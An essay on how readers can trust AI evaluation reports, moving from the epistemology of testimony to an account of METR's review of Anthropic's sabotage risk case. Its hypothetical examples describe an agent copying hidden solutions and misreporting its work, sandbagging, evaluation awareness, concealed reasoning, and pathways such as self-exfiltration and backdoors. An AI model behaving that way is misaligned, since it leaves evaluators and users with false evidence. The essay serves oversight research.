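# Verifying AI evaluation results when the evaluated systems may shape them

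## What does an AI evaluation report ask its reader to take on trust?

An AI evaluation tests an AI model on tasks or in situations and scores what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can find security holes in software. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying to a user. Developers, the companies that train the models, run these tests before a release and publish the results in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators run their own tests or review the developer's claims. Customers, regulators, journalists and other researchers then use the results.

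Very few readers of an AI evaluation report have repeated its tests, so they believe the figure because somebody reported it. Philosophers call such a report testimony, meaning a statement that one person offers as true and that another may come to believe for that reason. Most of what anyone knows about medicines or distant countries also comes from testimony. AI evaluation adds a complication, because in some set-ups an AI agent (a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser) can edit the files that decide its own score. Readers also often get little besides the score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) complains that when models are released, the public is asked "to trust benchmark results without evidence".

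### Who wants what from the result

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder has trained a coding agent and wants to sell it. Alder asks Brook, a nonprofit with a dozen staff, to measure how well the agent fixes software bugs.

Alder wants to release on time and have somebody else confirm its claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment can confirm a developer's claims and provide independent methods and expertise that the developer may lack. Brook wants a correct result that it can publish. It also wants to be invited to test the next model, which is a less comfortable motive. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

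Auditors, red teams and government institutes may also take part. An auditor compares a company's claims and procedures with stated criteria. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes among an auditor's questions whether a system's processes, controls and performance are what the company claims. A red team tries to break the model's safeguards. Government institutes want measurements they can compare across models and countries. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, have pooled their advice in *Best Practice* (2026).

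The reader of an evaluation report might be a compliance officer at a bank that may use Alder's agent on its code. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that firms may receive evaluation reports from vendors instead of running every test themselves. The officer needs to know what the bank can conclude from the result and what nobody tested.

### From the model to the report

Alder starts by choosing a version of the model. Training produces many checkpoints, or saved states, and Brook may test a different one from the one Alder sells. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. If a report gives only a product name, the reader can't tell which version produced the score. Brook may not know exactly which model answered its queries either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists practical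 problems for evaluators, including overloaded providers that swap in weaker or compressed models without notice and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. The tested model normally has no influence on which version is tested.

Next, Brook picks 90 short repair tasks and 10 long ones that would each take a skilled engineer more than a day. It keeps the tasks secret because a model that had the answers in its training data could score well from memory, a problem evaluators call contamination. The reader gets a description and perhaps a sample, and has to trust that the rest of the tasks are sound. The agent cannot influence the selection unless Brook used the same model to help write the tasks.

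Brook then builds the harness, the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. These choices can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Developers may also influence the harness. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. A reader who sees one paragraph about the harness cannot work out what result a different harness would have produced. The agent works inside the harness, and an open file permission may let it reach something that Brook meant to keep from it.

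The agent has the most freedom during the run. Brook gives it five attempts at each task, 500 runs in all, and no one watches most of them live. The agent may simply do the work. It may also cheat, raising its score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task, which many researchers call reward hacking. It may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently. And it may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Evaluators have documented all three behaviors, including agents that looked up the answers online and a model that reasoned about failing physics questions on purpose.

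All this leaves a transcript, a step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did. The harness produces the transcript, but the model writes much of what it contains. Kirgis and colleagues sort the items in such records by the component that generates them, a distinction that matters for trust. If the harness logs that a command opened a certain file, that entry doesn't depend on what the agent claims. But the agent's closing summary is its own account of its work, and so is its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is often the only part of the transcript that shows what the model intended. The bank's compliance officer will probably see none of the transcript, or only a few excerpts that Brook selected.

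A scorer then decides whether each attempt succeeded. For the short repairs, Brook uses a program that runs automatic checks. For the long ones, it also wants to assess the quality of the code, so it adds a model judge, which is a language model that acts as a scorer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators compare such a judge with human verdicts on a representative sample. Unless Brook publishes that comparison, the reader has to assume that the judge scores accurately. The agent affects this step through the code and explanation it submits, which the judge reads.

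Brook then discards and repeats twelve runs in which a server failed, which nobody would dispute. Runs that look like cheating are harder, since Brook must decide what counts as cheating and whether to score those runs as failures. These decisions can change the result substantially. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it estimated that the model could handle tasks of roughly 13 hours, but only about 6 hours once it disallowed successes that came from cheating. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell which rule produced it. The agent can also affect which runs are counted, because crashing its machine or refusing a task may remove the run.

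The analysis turns 500 outcomes into a few numbers. If the agent repairs a fault in three of five attempts, Brook can record a success (at least one attempt worked), a failure (not all of them did) or 0.6. All three are legitimate, but they measure different things. Analysts also rely on AI systems to get through the material. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). If the helper is the tested model or a close relative, the tested model can influence the analysis too.

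In the last step, Brook drafts the report, and its contract may let Alder strike out confidential passages. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* approved which non-public information METR could disclose. That is a reasonable condition for seeing trade secrets, but the reader cannot judge the importance of a missing passage. The agent is involved in this step only if Brook lets it draft.

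Brook's report gives a success rate of 64%, or 320 of 500 runs. On the long tasks the agent succeeded in 20 of 50 runs, and Brook concludes that it can sometimes finish more than a day's engineering work without help. That conclusion depends on one claim, that the 20 long successes were real repairs. This claim is load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion would change if the claim were false.

### Reproducing, checking, accepting

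The bank could have someone reproduce the report's result by running the same version of the agent on the same tasks in the same harness to see whether the result is again about 64%. It could have someone check the records by reading transcripts, rescoring the submitted code, and comparing the logs with the report's text. Or it could accept the figure on Brook's word.

Reproduction is the strongest of these against a slip in Brook's arithmetic or an invented number, but it does much less against a flaw in the test itself. If the agent got its score by finding a file that Brook left accessible by mistake, a second run will probably yield the same score, because the file is still there. The records may show what happened if they are complete and no one has altered them. Attestation, which is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a stated program ran on stated inputs and gave the recorded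 output, can support the claim that the records are unaltered, but it cannot establish that the program was a good test.

### Three ways for the report to be wrong

Honest mistakes are common, even in widely used tests. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a set of tasks in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service desk, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline policy the agent was supposed to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. Mistakes can also inflate an agent's score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues describe an agent in the official τ-Bench software whose worked examples included actual test questions.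 They discovered the overlap only after they had finished the agent's runs.

A person or a company can also distort a result. Alder might send Brook a more cautious version than the one it sells, or Brook might soften a sentence to keep its access. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small and may come to depend financially on the companies they evaluate. This is evidence about incentives, not proof that any particular evaluator has distorted a result. The usual remedies, familiar from other kinds of auditing, are disclosure of interests, independent funding, and penalties for false statements.

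The remaining source of distortion is the tested model, which those remedies do not address. Suppose that Brook's sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works, contained a forgotten folder with finished repairs for some of the long tasks. In 16 of its 20 successes on long tasks, the agent copied the repair from the folder, renamed the variables, and wrote in its summary that it had traced the fault by reading the code. The repairs worked, so they passed the automatic checks, and the model judge rated the explanation highly. Without the copied repairs, the agent succeeded in 4 of 50 long runs, or 8% instead of 40%. The overall success rate would only fall from 64% to 61%, so the headline figure would not look suspicious.

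Brook reads a random 20 of the 320 successful transcripts and finds nothing wrong. A sample of that size has about a 35% chance of missing all 16 bad runs. Every sentence Brook then publishes is sincere and follows from a defensible procedure, even though the conclusion about day-long work has lost most of its support.

A better evaluator would have read all 20 long successes, since so much depended on them, and would have caught this case because the harness logged the opening of the folder. But suppose the agent had instead sandbagged, leaving a plausible bug in ten long repairs that it could have completed. If the agent writes nothing about its reasons, a deliberate failure can look identical to an honest one. The government institutes' guidance makes a related point about evaluation awareness, that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Brook's honesty can't prevent sandbagging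 from distorting the results, because the evidence was misleading before Brook saw it. Reading the transcripts more carefully would help only if they contained some sign of the sandbagging.

None of this requires an agent with a long-term plan. A habit of taking shortcuts would have been enough to produce the 16 bad runs. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for any long-term goal beyond the task at hand.

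### Why evaluators do not repeat every test

The simplest reason is cost. Brook's 500 runs would use 50 billion tokens at 100 million each, and paying people to read the transcripts would add to the expense. According to the institutes' guidance, it is still an open question what an evaluator with a small budget should do first.

Secrecy is another obstacle to repeating a test. If Brook gave its tasks to everyone who wanted to repeat the test, the tasks would eventually end up in training data and stop measuring anything. For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency, started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, as ANSI (2026) reported. This protects the test but also prevents outsiders from rerunning it themselves.

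Readers must also trust that the evaluators had enough access to the model. Many outside evaluators get only what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read the answers. High-stakes questions may require access to the model's internals, training data, source code or logs, and the developer decides who gets it. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders given nearly the same access as the developer's employees, should be better placed to answer such questions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, who may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The researcher Sydney Von Arx objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that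 none of them can read the company's internal messages. Developers also don't always require outsiders to replicate their results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety policy 50% on this criterion because the policy promised to publish evaluation materials but did not require any third party to replicate the results.

Time before release may be the tightest limit. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the model Astra but received four, and cut the scope of its assessment to fit. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A schedule as short as SecureBio's also leaves no time for a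 second team to repeat the work before release.

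## When is it reasonable to believe a report one has not checked?

Suppose Alder now asks Brook for a second report, this time on safety. Brook tests the agent in 300 situations where it could leak customer data or plant a fault in a bank's code. The agent does neither, and Brook concludes that it is safe for banks to use. Brook's staff are good at this work, but Alder's fees made up 40% of Brook's income last year. The bank's compliance officer has the report but cannot repeat the tests.

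Philosophers have argued about positions like hers since the eighteenth century, and hardly any doubt that people learn from what others tell them. David Hume, the usual starting point for the stricter side of the debate, called reasoning from other people's reports "necessary to human life" and thought no other kind of reasoning was more common or useful. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the line and observes that both sides mostly accept it. The two sides disagree about how and when a hearer gains knowledge this way.

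Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before she believes a report, and that these reasons must ultimately come from something other than testimony, such as her own observation. Anti-reductionists hold that she may believe the report by default. Both sides accept that other reasons, called defeaters, can remove or weaken the justification for a belief. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver may believe what he hears until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

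Alder's fees might work like the blindfold, so it matters whether the officer knows about them. Assume at first that she doesn't.

### Hume, Reid and Coady

Hume held that people trust reports because they have found that many earlier ones matched the facts, and they infer that the next one probably will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides this reasoning into three steps: the hearer perceives that somebody said something, remembers that people have mostly been right, and concludes that this statement is probably true. Philosophers call this view global reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference, and because the evidence concerns testimony as a whole.

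This view is fairly generous to the officer. Most of what people have told her has been true, so she has some reason to believe what Brook tells her. If she later hears about the fees, her experience of people who praise what they are paid to praise also gives her some reason to doubt it. Hume himself listed a witness's interest in what he affirms among the grounds for suspicion.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, denied that trust has to wait for evidence. He argued that if people learned to trust by checking, trust would grow with experience, but small children trust the most and adults learn to trust less. People believe their eyes without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought they had a similar right to believe one another. He held that God or nature has given people a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe, and some sense of when not to trust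 a speaker. On this view, the officer may believe Brook without checking first.

An obvious weakness in the comparison is that people, unlike eyes, can gain from misleading us. Reid has to answer that we can sense when not to trust them, and whether we are good at this is partly a question for psychologists.

C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) argues against Hume's side on grounds of circularity. Suppose I want evidence that people generally speak the truth. I check what Alice told me by asking Bill, and I check Bill by asking Carly. To check Carly, I must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or find a fourth person, who will also need checking. I could check the facts myself, but only for a tiny share of what I believe about history, medicine or biology. Global reductionism therefore seems to imply that people are hardly ever justified in believing what they are told. Coady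 takes this as a reason to reject the demand for independent evidence.

Goldman thinks it may be possible to meet the demand. A young child mostly hears people talk about things that the child and the speaker can both see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and can also see where the speaker is looking. That gives the child some first-hand evidence that people tend to talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman says he doesn't want to press this suggestion very hard. Even if it works, it supports trust in remarks about cats and toys, and the officer would still need a reason to extend that trust to safety reports on AI agents.

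### Reasons to trust this speaker

Elizabeth Fricker used that gap to argue against the global view. Testimony is too mixed for a single verdict on its reliability. People are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. Her alternative, local reductionism, requires grounds for thinking that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer may believe him because he has said such things before and each time she visited and saw the animal. She confirmed those reports herself without relying on anyone else's testimony, so her justification isn't circular.

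Fricker objects that anti-reductionism permits gullibility. If hearers need no positive reasons to believe a report, they may believe an anonymous blogger whenever they have no evidence against the post. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to record, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence for or against this, and it would be unreasonable to believe it.

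The local view, which requires positive reasons for believing a report, has awkward cases too. Three-year-olds haven't lived long enough to check their parents' record, yet they surely learn from what their parents tell them. A traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker exempts children, so that only adults need positive reasons. Tim Kenyon, another defender of the local view, replies that the traveller can draw on information from the context even without knowing the speaker. For example, a stranger giving directions usually has little to gain by lying.

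On Fricker's view, the officer should not believe Brook yet, because she knows nothing about Brook. She can't go and look for herself, as the friend of the puppy owner could, and Brook's staff list, earlier reports and reputation all reach her as more testimony. The local view escapes Coady's circle when the speaker is a friend, but it is much less clear that it does when the speaker is an institution. The officer could get some evidence of her own by giving the agent twenty of Brook's test situations and checking whether the results match Brook's.

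Tyler Burge (1993) defends default trust with an argument that doesn't depend on Reid's claims about human nature. His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept a claim that she understands and that is presented to her as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Roughly, he reasons that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source tends towards the truth. The entitlement doesn't rest on any experience of speakers, so it would cover the officer even if nobody had ever checked an evaluator's work.

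Goldman objects that Burge's principle, which entitles people by default to believe what they are told, cannot settle whether to believe a report because the hearer's experience of the speaker matters too much. If somebody in the street asserts a sophisticated mathematical proposition, whether a passer-by should believe it depends on whether the speaker is a professor of mathematics she knows or a nine-year-old. The principle also doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since she is entitled by default to believe each of them and cannot believe both. Burge can reply that facts about the speaker strengthen or cancel an entitlement that was already there. Goldman allows for this reply, but even then, evidence about the speaker largely determines what to believe in any case worth arguing over.

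Some anti-reductionists ask more of the hearer. Goldberg and Henderson, for example, require her to watch for defeaters. If Brook disclosed the fees on the last page and the officer never reads last pages, the officer fails this requirement, even though she has no doubts about Brook.

Lackey thinks both camps have looked at only half of the exchange. She thinks the hearer needs only enough positive reasons that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, but the speaker must also in fact be reliable. An example from Sanford Goldberg, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests why the speaker's side matters. Fred, whom Wilma knows to be reliable, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he made it up and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same evidence in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only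 in the first.

In David James Barnett's counterexample, two strangers report on the traffic. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the hearer can't tell which is which. It seems odd to say that the hearer is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar when she has the same grounds for believing each. Someone who shares Lackey's view could answer that the hearer is equally blameless in both cases, but only one of her beliefs is well supported. I don't see a decisive argument on either side, because they may mean different things by "justified".

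Suppose that Alder's money has made Brook a little too lenient, and that the officer has no way of knowing this. Reid and Burge would still consider it reasonable for her to believe the report. On Lackey's view, however, her belief is already defective, because Brook is no longer a reliable speaker.

### When the officer learns about the fees

Once the officer reads the disclosure, most of this disagreement stops mattering, because all of these philosophers would tell her not to treat the model as safe just because Brook says so. She now has a defeater, a reason to doubt the report, and all of their views allow for defeaters. Reid and Burge would no longer have her trust the report by default. Her experience of paid praise weakens Hume's inference, and Fricker's demand for evidence of sincerity becomes harder to meet. On Lackey's view, it is no longer reasonable for her, as the hearer, to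 rely on Brook's word alone.

The fees are a reason for her to give Brook's conclusion less weight, but not a reason to believe the model is unsafe. How much less weight to give it is an empirical question. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

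With a gap of that size, a reader might learn little from a company-sponsored study that doesn't criticise a drug. Suppose there are 100 drugs and the nonprofit studies are always right, so 38 of the drugs deserve an unfavourable conclusion. If company-sponsored studies of the same drugs criticise only 5 of those 38, the other 95 drugs escape criticism, and 62 of them are good. A reader who sees no unfavourable conclusion in a company-sponsored study should then be about 65% confident in the drug, up from 62% before reading the study. The true gap may well have a more innocent explanation, such as companies sponsoring studies of drugs that already look promising, and findings about cancer drugs may not apply to AI agents. Still, a reader can learn very little from a sincere and competent report when it would probably have appeared even if its conclusion were false.

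The officer can also ask which parts of Brook's work the money could have influenced. To please a client, Brook might have chosen mild situations or decided that a borderline run didn't count as a leak, but it is unlikely to have miscounted 300 runs.

A defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose that Alder paid in advance, that the contract lets Brook publish whatever it finds, and that Brook criticised Alder's previous model in public. If the officer knows all this, the anti-reductionist default applies again, and she may believe the report. Fricker would want to know where she learned it. If her only source is Brook's own website, she is relying on Brook's word to trust Brook's report, and the positions disagree again.

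### Relying on experts

Part of the officer's trouble is that she isn't an expert. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an anti-reductionist complaint that reductionists grant knowledge only to someone who has evaluated the testimony for herself. Scientists would also fail to meet that standard.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then divided up more than two million pictures to find and measure 47 events of the sort they wanted. One group, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent around 60 person-years on about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters couldn't have done the theoretical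 work that might follow from the results, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. The chain can have several links, as when a patient asks one doctor to recommend another, but it must end with someone who has the evidence. In the case of the physicists, he says that either each of them knows the result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the team knows it and no single member does. For a layperson, he draws the unwelcome conclusion that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because she can raise an objection but only the experts can judge whether it is good.

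Hardwig makes an exception to this deference for experts who have a stake in the conclusion, are lying, or are covering for their peers. He adds that such objections to an expert's honesty or motives matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts. Another evaluator with access to Brook's transcripts can test the argument on its merits and will tend to notice a bias. The officer can't, so she is right to care more about the fees than a colleague of Brook's would.

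Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as "blind". A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert is better placed than another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could supply them: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people who judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

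Arguments can help a layperson in two ways. Sometimes she can follow the reasoning and see for herself that it holds. The officer can work out that an agent that leaks data in 1% of runs would still get through 300 independent runs without a leak about 5% of the time. "No leaks in 300" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds if the bank plans 10,000 runs a year. She cannot check other claims this way, such as whether Brook's situations resemble what happens inside a bank. For those she can only watch how the experts argue. If Brook keeps answering a critic's objections and the critic has no answer to Brook's points, that is some sign that Brook knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and he warns that quick and smooth replies may only show practice in debating.

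Agreement from other experts adds support only if they reached their view at least partly independently. In his account, credentials are also a form of agreement, since established experts certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that those experts think fundamental. The officer might learn from a certificate that Brook follows accepted practice, but would still have to trust whoever decided what that practice is.

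Interests are often easiest for a layperson to discover, as they were here. A bias across a whole field is much harder to see. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funds. Something similar could happen among evaluators, since METR admits that its work with unreleased models encourages it to stay on good terms with developers. If every evaluator needs access from the companies, comparing Brook with a competitor won't expose the bias they share.

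Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence available to a layperson judging an expert. He argues that she can sometimes check whether the expert's past answers were right, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anybody there can look up and see. If an expert keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can recognise the expertise.

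Relying on a track record works less well for safety reports. If Brook says that a model is safe and the model then leaks a bank's records, the failure may become public. If no leak is reported, the model may have been safe, or it may have leaked records without anyone noticing. Developers also replace their models often, so much of Brook's track record will concern models that the bank isn't going to use.

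A more general objection is that a layperson needs some expertise to use any of these signs well, such as knowing which credentials mean something and which conflicts of interest are serious. I think this is right about hard cases, where the signs conflict, but too pessimistic about easy ones. The officer doesn't need to understand AI evaluation to see that 40% of somebody's income is a large share.

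In psychology, Dan Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental capacities with which people guard against misinformation. People can assess the source, such as whether the speaker is competent and honest, and the content, such as whether the claim fits with what they already believe. The idea gives some support to Reid's claim that people have a sense of when not to trust.

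The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber read research in social psychology as showing that people are poor at telling when a particular statement is false. That would be a problem for reductionists, who expect hearers to find good reasons for trust, but the entry also cites Sperber among those who argue the opposite. Even if Sperber is right, I expect vigilance to do badly on a document like Brook's. The officer noticed the fees because somebody had written them down, but she can't watch anybody's face and has few prior beliefs about AI agents that the claims could contradict.

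### Whether a model can testify

The statements considered so far came from people or organisations, but Brook's report also relies on what the agent wrote. Suppose the agent opened a file of customer records in 12 of the 300 runs, and each time wrote in its closing summary that it had used the file only to reproduce a bug. Brook's reviewers believed the summaries and counted the runs as safe. Should they have treated those claims as testimony or as instrument readings?

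What a reader should check depends on whether the source of a report is more like an instrument or a witness. A thermometer can be inaccurate but not insincere, while a witness can be both, so the reader has to consider a witness's sincerity as well as their accuracy.

The assurance view of testimony offers the clearest case for saying that a machine cannot testify. Its defenders, including Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran, argue that a person who tells somebody something does more than produce evidence. She invites the hearer to trust her and guarantees that what she says is true. A fingerprint is evidence that somebody was in the room whether or not he meant to leave it, but nobody can give a guarantee by accident. If Brook's director assures the officer that the model is safe and it isn't, the officer can demand an explanation and hold him to account, which she can't do with the agent.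 Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way that humans do. If they are right, the agent's summary is closer to a fingerprint than to a guarantee. Brook can vouch for the agent's claim by repeating it in the report, but then Brook needs its own grounds for believing it.

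Lackey objects to the assurance view with an example of an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend has assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about the friend, it is hard to see why your belief should be better supported than hers. So perhaps the assurance isn't what justifies your belief. A defender might answer that Evelyn benefits from an assurance the friend gave to somebody, whereas nobody has given one in the agent's case. That seems to me a good reason to want a responsible person somewhere in the chain, but it doesn't rule out learning from a source that isn't responsible.

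Another of Lackey's examples suggests that a speaker can pass on knowledge without having the belief. Stella, a creationist, teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because it is in the textbooks. She doesn't believe it, but the children seem to know it after the lesson. If Stella can pass on knowledge this way, a model's lack of beliefs might not matter much either. Lackey also counts as a kind of testimony what a hearer can reasonably take an act of communication to convey, even if the speaker didn't intend to convey it. If a model can perform an act of communication, the agent's summaries could count as testimony of this kind.

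Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) take a similar view in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. They call model outputs testimony-like because they are fluent claims in ordinary language that people use in their own reasoning. They then apply to models two standards for trustworthy human speakers, competence and attention to what the audience needs, without assuming that a model believes or knows anything.

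From these they derive three conditions for relying on a particular output. The system should make the limits of its competence clear, including when a user pushes back or asks for confirmation. The user should be able to inspect and contest the basis of a claim, and a citation is not enough unless it supports that specific claim. The system should also treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge counts. The second condition is the most useful for Brook. "I used the file only to reproduce a bug" would pass if the summary pointed to the relevant commands and a reviewer could compare them with the log. Otherwise, the reviewer would have nothing to test the statement against.

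Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research focus on what systems do. They cite reliabilist views in philosophy, on which a source that reliably tracks the truth need not understand it or intend anything. They propose requiring demonstrated competence, falsifiable claims, and good epistemic conduct. Under this approach, reviewers can ask how often the agent's summaries are right without settling whether it understands or intends anything.

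The comparison with Stella is weakest when a model describes its own conduct. Stella was repeating a textbook based on someone's research. A model that answers a question about evolution may be in a similar position, since people who knew the subject wrote much of its training data. But no textbook records why a particular agent opened a particular file, so the model's general knowledge does not indicate whether its description of its own conduct is accurate. The same worry applies to its chain of thought.

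One difficulty with treating the model as an instrument is that a model with evaluation awareness may behave differently when it is being checked. People trust an ordinary bathroom scale because someone has compared it with known weights and because it behaves the same way whoever is looking. If a scale showed two kilograms too little whenever a doctor was in the room, a technician who tested it alone would find nothing wrong. Similarly, Brook could check 100 summaries against the logs, find all of them accurate, and still not know how accurate the summaries will be when the agent has no sign that anyone is checking. The reliability that Marchal and colleagues ask for would then have been shown only under inspection, and the bank needs it at other times too.

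Human witnesses sometimes adjust what they say to suit their audience, and people deal with this through methods such as punishing perjury and remembering who lied to them. Most of these methods depend on the speaker having something to lose, so they don't transfer easily to AI models. The arguments for trusting reports by default don't transfer easily either. Reid based his on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and whether training gives a model a comparable tendency has to be checked for each model. Burge based his on the idea that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, which is much more contested now that software writes fluent prose.

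That leaves something like Fricker's standard for what the agent says about itself. Brook's reviewers need positive reasons to believe the 12 summaries, and those reasons can't come from the agent. If the harness recorded every command somewhere the agent couldn't reach, the reviewers can see which records the agent read and whether it sent them anywhere. The log won't show why the agent opened the file, but the officer most needed to rely on the claim about whether the data left the machine.

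## What do outside reviewers check, and what do they take on the developer's word?

Brook's reviewers can learn from a log which files the agent opened, but Brook's machines hold no record of how Alder trained it. Suppose Alder penalised the agent in training whenever its chain of thought mentioned cheating. The agent may then have learned to cheat without mentioning it, and a chain of thought with no sign of cheating would be much weaker evidence than the reviewers think. Only Alder knows whether it trained the agent this way, so Brook has to ask and then decide how much to trust the answer.

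METR has put questions like this to developers several times and has described the process most fully in its reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (2026), so the officer's doubt about Brook's fees doesn't apply here. However, METR still needs the companies to give it access.

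METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low. In a thread on X about the review, it noted that it had critiqued the evidence and arguments Anthropic presented and had not built a case of its own.

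### Anthropic's case and METR's access

Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4. The first was that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second was that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to. The third was that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

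Anthropic then went through nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. The model might deliberately do poor work on all safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, plant backdoors in code for later models to use, or poison those models' training data. It might leak secrets to harm the company, copy itself to outside computers and operate alone, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on Anthropic's computers. It might also sabotage research at other AI developers or distort decisions in major governments.

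METR agreed that each pathway added little risk. It agreed with the claim about unreliability and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. Its main worry was that Opus 4 might conceal bad motives without having to reason in words about doing so. Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning covered only complex tasks, and leaving a motive unmentioned is a simple one.

Besides the public evidence, METR received existing documents and written answers, and interviewed staff. The documents included the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples from the model's behavioural tests, and the evidence Anthropic had earlier used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. Evidence from an earlier decision has an advantage over answers to a reviewer's questions because the company did not compile it with that reviewer in mind, though Anthropic still chose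 which documents to share.

Anthropic also let METR compare the full report with the planned public version and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the missing text bore on its disagreements. It found the redactions small, accurately marked and justified. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how far Opus 4 differed from the earlier Sonnet 3.7 and the later Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added to the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. In its later report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would ask every internal and external reviewer to comment on the redactions.

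### The assurance checklist

Near the start of the review, METR sent Anthropic a list of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain. METR calls this an assurance checklist.

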